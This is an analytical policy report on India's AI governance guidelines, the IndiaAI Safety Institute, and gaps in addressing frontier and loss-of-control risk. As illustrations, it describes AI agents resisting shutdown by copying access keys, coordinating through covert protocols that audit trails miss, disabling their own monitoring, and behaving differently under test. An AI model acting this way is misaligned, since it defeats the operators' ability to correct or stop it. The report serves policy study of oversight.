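# How India's AI governance treats frontier and catastrophic AI risk

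## Frontier risk and India's place in the AI industry

India governs artificial intelligence (AI) through general laws, most of which predate the technology, and through voluntary measures. Its main policy document, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, came out on 5 November 2025 and is not legally binding. In October 2026 the minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the risks of AI now warranted a law. He also promised a public consultation paper, which had not appeared by 6 December 2026. No Indian company trains models as capable as the best American and Chinese ones, but India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country. If one of the most advanced AI systems causes a disaster in India, a foreign company will very probably have built it.

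A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. This definition follows the British usage quoted in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024). Because the definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 has since fallen behind without changing, and a country's own models can improve every year without ever reaching the frontier. A program that only reads chest X-rays is not a frontier model, however well it reads them, because it is not general-purpose. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. The leading ones are in the United States (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and China.

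Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm as severe as mass casualties or the failure of critical systems, through misuse, accident or loss of control. For example, a model could give someone with little training in biology step-by-step help in making and spreading a dangerous pathogen.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. Suppose a utility uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to keep a power grid's software running. The agent copies its access keys to an outside server so that a shutdown will not interrupt the task, and when engineers cancel one set of keys, it continues working with another. Loss of control need not be catastrophic, since an agent that escapes control on a test network may damage nothing of value. A catastrophe can also happen without loss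 of control, as in the pathogen case, where the model does exactly what its user asks.

Deployment harm is harm from a particular use of AI, such as a deepfake, a wrong diagnosis, or a bank's software rejecting loan applicants from one district although they repay as reliably as anyone else. In its summary of the guidelines, the Press Information Bureau (2025), the Indian government's press office, gave five examples of risks, all of them deployment harms: bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency.

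### Rules for models and rules for applications

A frontier model usually reaches the people it affects through several companies. The developer trains the model on a large cluster of chips, tests it, and then offers it as a service or publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A software firm might then use the model to build a tool that summarises medical records. A hospital in Pune buys the tool, and a doctor relies on its summary to treat a patient. A government can intervene at either end of this chain.

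Rules for models apply to the developer. They can require the developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release (pre-deployment testing), guard its weights against theft, report serious incidents, or hold back a model that fails its tests. Rules for applications apply to the hospital or, in the loan example, the bank. They might require the hospital to keep a doctor responsible for every diagnosis and the bank to explain every refusal, whichever model the software uses.

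The case for application rules is good, and it is stronger in India than in most places. The harm a model does depends heavily on how it is used. The same model can write wedding invitations and sort emergency patients, but only the sorting needs close supervision. A banking regulator also understands lending far better than a new AI authority would. Application rules spare small domestic model builders the cost of elaborate testing, and they apply to hospitals and banks, which are clearly under Indian jurisdiction.

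Application rules cover only particular uses of AI, which leaves gaps for catastrophic risk. Someone who uses an ordinary subscription to plan an attack on a water system is not supervised the way a bank is. If an agent escapes its developer's control during testing, it has no customers yet, so rules about customers' conduct do not apply. A hospital that uses a model to summarise records has no practical way to find out whether the same model would help a poisoner, because that takes specialists, time and deep access to the model, preferably before release. Application rules may well be enough for deployment harm, but for catastrophic risk they omit the stage before release, when someone could still keep a dangerous model from reaching the public.

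A state can examine AI models without having binding law. Mohanty and Bharadwaj noted in June 2024 that Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the UK AI Security Institute) had already tested five models although it had no regulatory powers, whereas the European Union's AI Office could exercise legal powers under the EU's AI Act. They write that companies only briefed officials on the possible risks of their models before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where participating companies made a voluntary public commitment to independent testing of their models.

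India chose to concentrate on applications. The Press Information Bureau describes the guidelines as risk-based and proportional, and states that they do not allow "unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". That wording is strong for a document that nobody can enforce, and it covers deployment, not training or release. The binding rules India has since added also concern use. Krishnan (2026) reports in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* that, since 20 February 2026, social media platforms have had to put permanent labels on synthetic media and take down AI-generated content within three hours of a flag from the authorities, or within two hours if the material is sexual. These duties apply to companies such as Instagram and YouTube as carriers of content, and do not regulate how anyone trains an image generator.

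Older law covers everything else. Pawan Duggal, a legal scholar whom Krishnan interviewed, said that India still relies mainly on the Information Technology Act of 2000 and that courts have to stretch its provisions to fit AI. He wants a comprehensive statute on the European model. His complaint is mostly about uncertainty over liability and security, though, and a statute could resolve that without any rules on frontier models.

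### India as a user and as a builder

OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India in February 2026. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated 180 million monthly users for January, according to TechCrunch's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*. The two figures are compatible, since many people open an app once a month but not every week. Sensor Tower's estimates for other assistants were 118 million for Google's Gemini, 19 million for Perplexity and 12 million for Meta AI.

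By November 2026, Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, was saying that India had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country and that its user base had doubled since January. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) points out that Singh gave no January baseline, so the doubling does not establish a current total, such as 200 million or more.

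Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has a narrower user base in India. In Anthropic's sample of about a million conversations from one week of November 2025, India accounted for 5.8% of use, second only to the United States. Adjusted for working-age population, it ranked 101st out of 116 countries. Software tasks made up 45% of Indian use, the highest share anywhere, and four states with big technology industries accounted for more than half of Indian use. India is therefore a large market for Claude because of its population and its programmers, rather than because of wide adoption.

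India's user numbers may also give it less leverage over frontier developers than one might expect, because those users do not necessarily bring in much revenue. TechCrunch describes AI companies giving up income for growth in India's price-sensitive market, and EconoTimes reports that Singh named converting active users into paying subscribers as a challenge for OpenAI. The companies do want to be in India, however. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026. In the same week, OpenAI announced plans for offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru, and for data-centre capacity with the Tata Group that would let its most advanced models run in India.

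The Indian government subsidises computing power and supports domestic AI models. According to Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026), by July 2026 it had approved 237 projects, signed up 15 providers of computing services and allocated 9.3 million GPU hours. A GPU is the type of chip on which developers train and run AI models, and a GPU hour is one such chip working for one hour. About 1,060 chips running day and night for a year would supply 9.3 million hours, and with cooling they would draw perhaps one or two megawatts. OpenAI's planned capacity with Tata starts at 100 megawatts and could grow to 1,000. The comparison is rough, because the allocation did not necessarily cover a single year and the Tata capacity is still a plan, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much. Divided evenly among the 237 projects, the public allocation comes to about 39,000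 hours each, or four or five chips running for a year.

The government has selected 20 proposals for domestic models to support, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones. The best known come from the company Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). Others include a speech-to-speech model from Gnani.ai, multilingual models from BharatGen and a video generator from Avataar AI. Parameter counts are a poor measure of ability, and some of these projects do not aim at general capability. The government's own account is better evidence of where the models stand, because it has every reason to promote them and still does not claim that they are at the frontier. In September 2026 the IT ministry said that because India was not at the frontier of the technology, it saw no reason to pause AI research. A strict Indian rule for frontier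 models would therefore apply, for now, only to foreign companies.

### Who does what

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), headed by Vaishnaw, leads on AI policy. The IndiaAI Mission is the government programme that funds computing power, domestic models, datasets and training. Mohanty and Bharadwaj note that safety is its seventh pillar. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, handles reports of cyber incidents, including those involving AI. Sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India for banking, supervise the use of AI in the industries they already oversee.

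The Reserve Bank has had more influence on national policy than its remit would suggest. According to the law firm JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025), the drafting committee developed the guidelines' seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", from the bank's report on AI in finance. Given that origin, it is not surprising that the framework suits a lender's use of AI better than the training of a frontier model.

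The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, has no regulatory powers. None of these bodies is responsible for approving frontier models before release.

### From Bletchley to December 2026

India's position has moved several times since 2023, and most quickly in the second half of 2026.

- **November 2023.** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. India signs the declaration.
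- **May 2024.** At the Seoul summit India joins the ministerial statement. It is not among the ten countries that, with the EU, agree to form a network of AI safety institutes.
- **January 2025.** MeitY issues a report that sets out a principle-based approach to AI. The law firm AZB & Partners treats it as the foundation of the later guidelines in AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025).
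- **February 2025.** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **July 2025.** MeitY sets up the committee that drafts the guidelines.
- **5 November 2025.** MeitY releases the guidelines.
- **February 2026.** India hosts the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, and the rules on labelling and takedown come into force.
- **July 2026.** The ministry's most senior civil servant says that existing laws dealt with the first challenges of AI but that India may need a dedicated law, as Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reports.
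- **September 2026.** MeitY sees no reason for India to pause its AI work.
- **8 October 2026.** Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Its most important point, he says in IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), is "safety related to AI use".
- **23 October 2026.** Vaishnaw says that the risks of AI now warrant a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) sets this against the government's view of some months earlier that a law across all sectors was not necessary at that stage.
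- **6 December 2026.** The paper is late, and MeitY points to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

These events raise two questions. Does India's approach address frontier risk at all, or only the deployment harms that banks, hospitals and platforms can cause? And does India have any legal, commercial or diplomatic means of changing what frontier developers do?

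## What the 2025 guidelines say about loss of control

The committee that drafted the guidelines did count loss of control among the risks of AI. In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* it sorts those risks into six categories:

1. Malicious use, such as deepfakes, poisoned training data and inputs that mislead AI systems in critical infrastructure.
2. Bias and discrimination, such as a hiring decision that rests on inaccurate data.
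3. Transparency failures, such as using personal data to develop a system without the person's consent.
4. Systemic risks, including disruptions to the AI supply chain from market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation.
5. Loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety.
6. Threats to national security, such as disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons.

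Of the six risks the guidelines list, loss of control has the shortest entry and the only one without an example. The committee defines 28 terms in its glossary, but loss of control is not among them. The committee also leaves it out of the ten-point overview near the front, where it names the other five risks.

### The source of the categories

*India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) had already proposed five of the six categories, and the committee cites the paper. Amlan Mohanty later became the lead writer of the guidelines.

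The paper starts from a table of 13 risks. The row on national security includes the misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the last row is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence and might pursue goals at odds with humanity's interests. The guidelines omit both. The committee also rewrote the category of systemic risk. Mohanty and Sahu described it as the danger of relying on a few AI systems in sectors such as finance and healthcare, with "potentially catastrophic effects" if they fail, whereas the guidelines treat it as a supply chain problem.

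Mohanty and Sahu's paper argued that existential threats did not need regulation yet, which explains the omission of superintelligence. The omission of weapons is harder to explain, because the paper listed weapons misuse as an ordinary national security risk, not as one of the risks that could wait to be regulated.

The guidelines describe loss of control as AI systems making autonomous decisions without human oversight. They illustrate it with a news report from Spain, where an algorithm used by the police assessed a woman as safe and her husband then killed her. The algorithm gave a wrong answer, which is a deployment harm. It did not act against its operators' intentions, and nobody had trouble switching it off. The obvious remedy for a wrong answer is to have a person check it, which is more or less what the guidelines recommend.

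### The remedies

The committee returns to loss of control in two places, first in a passage on foresight. It notes that AI agents can now direct their own actions and work with other agents, and warns that advanced systems may set up covert protocols among themselves, or cooperate in ways that worsen security threats, spread disinformation and cause loss of control. This is the closest the guidelines come to frontier risk. In response, the committee asks for monitoring standards, audit trails and human involvement at critical decision points. This response is weaker than the warning, because an audit trail records the messages that systems exchange, and messages sent under a covert protocol will look innocent.

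The second place is a short subsection called "Mitigating Loss of Control". The committee reasons that people need ways to keep control of AI systems because these can evolve unpredictably. It says that, where appropriate, a person should be able to review or override a system's output at critical decision points, before it causes harm. For systems that work too fast for this, such as those used in high-speed trading, it suggests circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs triggered at a preset limit), automated checks or built-in constraints. Operators, especially in critical sectors, should also monitor and test their systems regularly, keep audit trails and have protocols for reporting problems.

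At the end of the chapter, the committee recommends that India "require" human oversight against loss of control, especially where critical infrastructure is involved. Neither its action plan nor its advice to industry repeats the recommendation. The glossary weakens it further by describing a human in the loop as someone whose expertise improves a system's performance and reliability, a role that doesn't require any power to stop the system.

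On 15 February 2026, just before the AI Impact Summit, the Press Information Bureau posted a shorter text, also called *India AI Governance Guidelines*. In November the committee had written that people should, as far as possible, have "final control" over AI systems. The February text says they should retain "meaningful control" wherever possible. Final control gives a person the last word, but meaningful control is a matter of degree, and a company could claim it while letting an AI system make most decisions alone. The February text sounds firmer on human oversight, with "mandating" in place of "require", but it limits this to sensitive and critical sectors, whereas the committee had wanted oversight "especially" in those sectors. It also omits the original's references to circuit breakers and covert coordination.

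The safest reading is that the November text remains the committee's position and that the February text is a loose summary of it, not a change of policy. The bureau's research unit wrote the summary, which links to the November document and also paraphrases principles unrelated to control. Neither version is binding.

### What the committee left out of its own source

The committee cites a report from RAND, an American research organisation, for the claim that AI systems may escape control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The Spanish police algorithm and a trading program would not meet this definition, because neither is general-purpose. The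 report lists deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as warning signs, and researchers have observed all three in advanced models.

Their recommendations are also much more specific than the committee's. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Recommendation of Somani and colleagues | Nearest counterpart in the guidelines |
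|---|---|
| A shared definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting it | None |
| Standard benchmarks for detection | Evaluation metrics and testing frameworks for AI in general, which the Institute would draft |
| Tracking of computing resources | None |
| Escalation protocols and regular drills at AI developers | Reporting protocols in critical sectors, and simulation exercises for policymakers |
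| Possible mandatory reporting of risks and incidents | A national database with voluntary reporting |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI developers | Complaint channels for people whom AI has harmed |
| Rapid and flexible containment measures | Circuit breakers and built-in constraints |
| Safety cases | None |
| Protection of model weights | None |

The committee kept most of the measures an operator can take once a system is in use, but few of the measures a developer must take before releasing it. Four gaps matter most for frontier models.

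The guidelines contain no capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which stricter safeguards begin to apply. For instance, a developer might decide not to release any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen without further protections. Without thresholds, nobody has to decide beforehand what would count as too dangerous.

The committee also did not propose any duty to test AI systems before deployment, so a company could release an untested model without breaching the guidelines. The committee does want the Institute to test and evaluate AI systems, and it suggests that firms publish the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

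The guidelines also leave out developers' safety plans. Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026) notes that Google, Meta, OpenAI and others had agreed at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. The committee could have endorsed those promises at no cost to any Indian start-up.

The guidelines, including their annexes, do not cover biological or chemical misuse. The introduction compares AI with nuclear energy and biotechnology only as technologies that can do good or harm.

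The fourth annex, which matches harms to Indian statutes, also has no row for loss of control, so a reader cannot tell which law the committee thought would apply. Six of its seven rows repeat, with small changes, a table from Mohanty and Sahu's paper. They cover sexual images of children, impersonation through deepfakes, discrimination in hiring, use of personal data without consent, misleading advertisements and breach of copyright. The committee added the seventh, on algorithmic trading that distorts the securities market. The annex is only illustrative, so omitting loss of control does not prove that India has no applicable law.

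Other governments were writing about loss of control at the same time. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), published less than three weeks after the guidelines, found the term in California's Senate Bill 53, a bill before the United States Senate, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the safety policies of some frontier developers. India was not behind in mentioning the risk, but it differed in giving frontier developers no specific steps to take to address it.

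Indian critics of the guidelines have not necessarily asked for this either. Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* calls for the guidelines to cover a wider range of risks, but the risks it proposes adding are job losses, environmental damage, loss of democratic oversight, and cultural and psychological harm.

### Voluntary measures and their incentives

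The committee relies on voluntary measures instead of duties, and expects these measures to be flexible and to carry no penalties. It describes statements of principle, technical standards, voluntary commitments (public pledges by companies, which no law enforces) and audits. Its example of a voluntary commitment is the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7, a group of rich democracies, adopted in its Hiroshima process. This example, in one row of an annex, is the guidelines' only reference to a set of rules for companies at the frontier.

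The committee recognises that companies may ignore voluntary measures, so it proposes incentives. Firms that adopt safeguards could get access to regulatory sandboxes, where they test products under supervision with some legal immunity. They could also receive government certification or technical help, and venture capitalists could favour them. The committee also hopes for pressure from competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings. The document sets no deadline, but it suggests that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule covering the next 9 to 12 months.

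These incentives could work well on a Bengaluru start-up that needs customers and investors, but they seem unlikely to work on a frontier developer. OpenAI does not depend on Indian venture capital, and an Indian certificate is a small reward for delaying a model it wants to sell worldwide.

The committee writes that some voluntary measures may become mandatory as the industry matures, and that sector regulators would then enforce them. But sector regulators supervise banks or hospitals, and no Indian regulator has general-purpose models as its sector. A paper on self-regulation from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, which the committee cites, similarly recommends sorting AI use cases by risk, with loss of control among the factors. Sorting by use case makes sense for a bank regulator but is awkward for loss of control, because a model's tendency to deceive its operators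 is a property of the model and may carry into every use.

### A trading algorithm and a foreign agent

A bank in Mumbai might use an algorithm that trades shares faster than any trader could follow. The bank would limit how much the algorithm may lose in a minute and how many orders it may send. If the algorithm crossed a limit, a circuit breaker would cut its connection to the exchange. Staff would then read the logs, find the fault and decide when to restart. The markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, already requires compliance reports from market intermediaries under its cybersecurity framework, which covers AI-driven trading.

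The committee's remedies fit this system very well. The algorithm affects the world through one channel, which the bank can close. Rupees and orders are easy to count, so the bank can specify exact limits. The bank and its regulator are both in India. The algorithm will not get around the breaker, because it can only place orders. This fit probably helps explain why trading is the committee's example in the subsection on loss of control, has its own glossary entry, and accounts for the only new row in the annex on statutes.

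Suppose an American developer trains a general-purpose agent and uses it internally for some months before selling access to a logistics company in Chennai. The company lets the agent negotiate with suppliers, book lorries and maintain its software. The remedies help somewhat here too, because the company can insist on approving every large payment, give the agent access only to the accounts it needs, and keep logs.

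The first difficulty is deciding which steps count as "critical decision points". An agent of this kind may take thousands of small steps a day, such as saving a password, opening an account or writing a script. Any of these could be the first step towards escaping control, but nearly all are harmless. Requiring a person to approve every step would make the agent useless. If the person approves only large payments, the agent can do a great deal unobserved, and much of what the reviewer knows about its work will come from the agent's own reports.

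A circuit breaker has a similar limit. The Chennai company can cancel its subscription, but that stops the agent for only one customer, and the same model keeps running for the others. If the agent has already copied itself or acquired resources elsewhere, cancelling may not stop even that agent. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control over significant resources before anyone notices. They add that detection now depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

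The months of internal use are the largest gap, because no Indian operator can yet review the agent's decisions or shut it down. Only the developer can retrain the model or withhold it, and the committee's remedies barely apply to the developer.

### Evidence of harm

The committee wants India to base its assessment of AI risk on empirical evidence of harm, which it proposes to collect in a national database of AI incidents. Companies, public bodies and individuals would report what went wrong, without being penalised for reporting, and analysts would look for patterns that could guide policy. The committee also says regulators should prioritise cases of "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being".

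This is good advice for frequent harms. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects one loan applicant in 200. After 100,000 applications, it will have wrongly rejected about 500 people, enough for a regulator to measure the error rate, see which districts fare worst and check whether a new rule has helped. The bank can also reverse its decisions and compensate the applicants. A regulator who acted on hunches instead of these records could impose costs on every lender without helping any borrowers. This matters particularly in India, where Mohanty and Sahu's interviewees complained that the state lacked technical expertise and enforced its rules inconsistently.

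A few years of incident data reveal little about the risk of rare disasters. If, for illustration, some kind of AI catastrophe had a 2% chance of happening in any given year, the chance of three years without one would be 0.98³, or about 94%, so an incident database would very probably show nothing. Yet the chance of at least one catastrophe over 30 years would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. At the usual 95% confidence level, three years without an event would rule out only annual probabilities above roughly 63%, because (1 − 0.63)³ is about 0.05. The real probability may be far lower than 2%, but three years without a catastrophe would not establish that.

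Even this calculation overstates the database's usefulness, because it assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. Each generation of frontier models can do things that the previous one could not. A regulator who sees a clean record for a model that writes emails learns very little about a successor that can break into computer networks.

Some harms leave no opportunity to learn from them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. After the first kind, a government could still study the report and do better next time. For the second, only preparations made in advance are useful. A legal expert whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed recognised the general problem, saying that regulation should be "risk-based, not harm-based because the harm has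 already occurred". They quote the remark with approval but then recommend gathering evidence of harm, which seems inconsistent with it.

The guidelines define an AI incident in two ways, and the choice affects whether the database would include near misses. The main text uses a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that counts an event only if it leads to harm. The glossary counts any malfunction or unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. If an agent disabled its own monitoring during a test but did no damage, the event would enter the database only under the glossary's definition. India should adopt that definition, because near misses may be the only evidence of loss of control available before a disaster.

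Reporting would also be voluntary, so a foreign developer whose agent misbehaves before release would have no particular reason to report it to an Indian database. By contrast, California, New York and the EU now require reports of AI incidents, according to The Future Society, a policy organisation.

The committee's position has some merit. If officials need no evidence of a risk, they can use imagined disasters to justify almost any control over technology or speech. They also have limited attention. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate considers the existential risk narrative speculative and complains that it dominates AI safety. Pornographic deepfakes already use the faces of women in India, and it would be wrong to make these women wait for help while officials discuss superintelligence.

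The committee was right to ask for evidence, but it was a mistake to ask mainly for evidence of harm, because other kinds are available earlier. Testers can find out whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen before anyone has used it for that. Experts can also be asked for their judgement. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) put questions about laws against AI catastrophes to 24 American specialists in a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Expert opinion is much weaker evidence than 500 wrongly rejected loans, but it is available before a catastrophe. Governments also plan for emergencies that have not yet happened. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China's national emergency plan of February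 2025 placed AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and epidemics.

The guidelines partly provide for action before harm occurs. Their advice to regulators covers threats to life as well as harm that has already occurred, and a regulator could reasonably apply that to a catastrophic risk. The committee also recommends periodic review of the whole framework, along with horizon scanning and scenario planning, which means studying possible developments before they arrive. Its action plan provides for new laws in response to "emerging risks and capabilities". Because this includes capabilities, a law could be passed in response to what AI systems can do, before anyone is harmed.

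The action plan's timing is poor, though. Its short-term, medium-term and long-term stages have no dates, and it leaves horizon scanning and new laws to the last stage, after awareness campaigns, common standards and pilot sandboxes. Horizon scanning should have come first, because the government would use it to judge whether it needed to hurry.

### Innovation over restraint, and the condition on the no-law finding

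One of the guidelines' seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", is milder than its name suggests. "All other things being equal", the committee writes, responsible innovation should take priority over cautionary restraint. Taken literally, this is a tie-breaker for cases where the arguments on both sides are equally strong. If a frontier model poses a serious risk of mass casualties, other things are not equal, and the principle does not settle whether to restrain it.

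A policy can also favour innovation and still prepare for disasters. The Trump administration is at least as enthusiastic about AI as India, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) argues that the administration's innovation-first approach does not remove the need for risk assessment and preparedness.

The committee's practical advice is a greater obstacle. It writes that regulators should avoid "compliance-heavy requirements" such as mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary". A rule requiring frontier developers to pass a safety test before releasing a model in India would be a mandatory approval. The exception leaves such a rule possible, but the committee does not describe what would make it necessary. It leaves the choice of instrument to the "appropriate regulator or agency", and it is unclear who that is for a general-purpose model. India had also withdrawn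 a March 2024 requirement that certain models get government permission, after sharp criticism.

The finding against a new law is also conditional. The committee claims only that existing laws can deal with many of the risks of AI. It concludes that a separate law is not needed "at this stage" and "given the current assessment of risks". The finding is therefore limited to the present, and it no longer holds if that assessment changes.

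Officials have not always repeated both conditions. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025) records a statement by the junior minister, Jitin Prasada, to the upper house of Parliament on 19 December 2025. Prasada said the guidelines state that India does not need a law covering all sectors "at this stage", but he left out the condition about the assessment of risks. He also confirmed that the guidelines create no new statutory mechanisms, such as independent audits or oversight bodies. The Press Information Bureau's summary of February 2026 omits the finding that India does not need a cross-sector law.

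The condition is weak because the committee did not explain what would satisfy it. The committee assigned the study of emerging risks to the Institute and two new bodies, an AI Governance Group of senior officials and an expert committee to advise the group. But it set no threshold at which their findings would call for a law, and because it prefers evidence of harm, the assessment would probably change late. In 2024, Mohanty and Sahu had suggested that Parliament give the government standby powers to quickly impose duties such as testing or human oversight once there was evidence of market failure. The committee did not take up the idea. Such evidence would probably still come too late to prevent a catastrophe, but the government would at least have the legal powers ready.

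The assessment changed within a year. EconoTimes reported that Vaishnaw said on 23 October 2026 that the risks of AI now warranted a law. His statement departed from the government's earlier position but was consistent with the guidelines' reasoning, which had tied that position to the risks as the committee saw them in 2025.

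## The AI Safety Institute's mandate and its capacity to test frontier models

The 2025 guidelines leave much of the technical work to the IndiaAI Safety Institute. The Institute could in principle test frontier models without a new law, but most of its funded projects concern bias and deepfakes, its budget line is very small, and official descriptions of it mention no test of a frontier model.

### From consultation to hub and spokes

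Before the Institute existed, Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, described a fear in industry that an Indian institute would become a rule-making body. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) predicted that the private sector would probably support an institute, partly because national testing capacity could "help counteract burdensome regulation". These views are compatible, since a company can support an institute that makes regulation less likely but dislike one that issues rules.

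MeitY consulted on a proposed AI safety institute in October 2024. Sanzgiri (2024), in *BSA Provides Guidance on India AI Safety Institute*, lists Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI among those who received the ministry's questions, along with trade associations, civil society groups and several of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs). The ministry therefore consulted some of the companies whose models the institute might test. It proposed that the institute serve as a hub for standards and not regulate industry.

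The clearest record of agreement on this point comes from a private meeting that the law firm Ikigai Law held with more than 20 people from companies, government, embassies, universities and civil society. According to the firm's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), they reached a consensus that the institute should have no regulatory powers, unlike the EU's AI Office. They wanted it to advise, develop ways of testing AI and support the existing regulators. This does not show that everyone MeitY consulted agreed.

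The government was slow to confirm this in public. In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house of Parliament, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would select the institute's members. Jitin Prasada's reply, published as the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), listed fellowships, hackathons and 27 planned data laboratories, but answered neither question.

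Vaishnaw announced the Institute on 30 January 2025, at an event mainly about subsidised chips and domestic AI models. The Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025) describes a body that the IndiaAI Mission would incubate and that would conduct research based on Indian datasets and suited to the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity. It has a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small centre sets the agenda and universities, research organisations and companies carry out the projects.

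In May 2025 the government invited partners to apply, and later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. Each partner must set up its own "cell", and the hub assigns work to the cells according to each partner's expertise. The Week's *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI* (2025) reports that Abhishek Singh, then head of the IndiaAI Mission, still described the Institute this way in October 2025.

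This design makes sense for a country with as many languages as India, since a university in Assam can test speech recognition in Assamese better than an office in Delhi can. It is less suited to confidential work on frontier models. A developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model will want to know exactly who can access it, and would probably prefer one secure team to a dozen campuses and start-ups. The hub could build such a team itself, but the call for partners describes the cells as the Institute's decentralised capacity and makes them responsible for its technical work.

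### What the Institute is supposed to do

IndiaAI gives the Institute four functions:

- research on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks
- frameworks, guidelines and protocols specific to India
- training and awareness programmes
- strengthening India's preparedness for "next-generation AI systems".

Of the four functions, only preparedness for next-generation systems appears to refer to frontier models, and IndiaAI does not explain what it involves. Research on benchmarks might also cover frontier risk, since a benchmark could measure whether a model helps with biological weapons. But none of the functions explicitly includes testing models before release. That is a little surprising, because MeitY told a parliamentary committee that it had held the 2024 consultation to consider an institute that would "rigorously assess AI models".

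The projects are a better guide to the Institute's priorities than the mandate. The government has funded 13 under the "Safe & Trusted AI" pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, to which the Institute belongs. It selected eight in a first round, before it had announced the Institute, and five in a second. The Press Information Bureau (2025) reported more than 400 proposals in the second round alone. The Tribune gives that round's themes as deepfake detection, bias mitigation and security testing. Sorted by the main risk or subject they address, the 13 projects look like this:

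| Risk or subject | Projects | Possible use for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4, including one on healthcare and one that measures fairness | Finds unfair outputs, but not dangerous capabilities |
| Deepfakes | 3, one of them on voices in real time | Detects fakes after someone has made them |
| Privacy | 1 | Slight |
| Explainability | 1, on AI for security | Slight |
| Auditing of algorithms | 1 | Slight |
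| Machine unlearning | 1 | Could remove dangerous knowledge from a model |
| Risk assessment of large language models | 1 | Could supply methods for testing |
| Security testing | 1 | Could supply methods for testing |
| Dangerous capabilities | 0 | – |
| Loss of control | 0 | – |

On a generous count, three of the 13 projects (23%) bear on frontier models, and none is mainly about dangerous capabilities or loss of control. This count is based on titles and themes, so a project may be broader than it appears, but one titled as a study of bias in healthcare is unlikely to be a programme on deceptive AI agents.

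One of the three projects, at IIT Jodhpur, studies machine unlearning in generative foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models. Machine unlearning removes the effect of particular training data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. A developer might use it to delete someone's medical records or to remove what a model has learned about growing pathogens. Applying the technique requires access to a model's weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not share the weights of their best models, so those companies will have to decide whether to use the result if the project succeeds.

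The plans for the Institute also emphasised bias, privacy and auditing. In July 2025, Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* listed machine unlearning, auditing tools and bias mitigation as the Institute's future research. These subjects matter a great deal for harm from deployed AI, which the guidelines' risk categories also cover in more detail than loss of control.

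### Resources and record in late 2026

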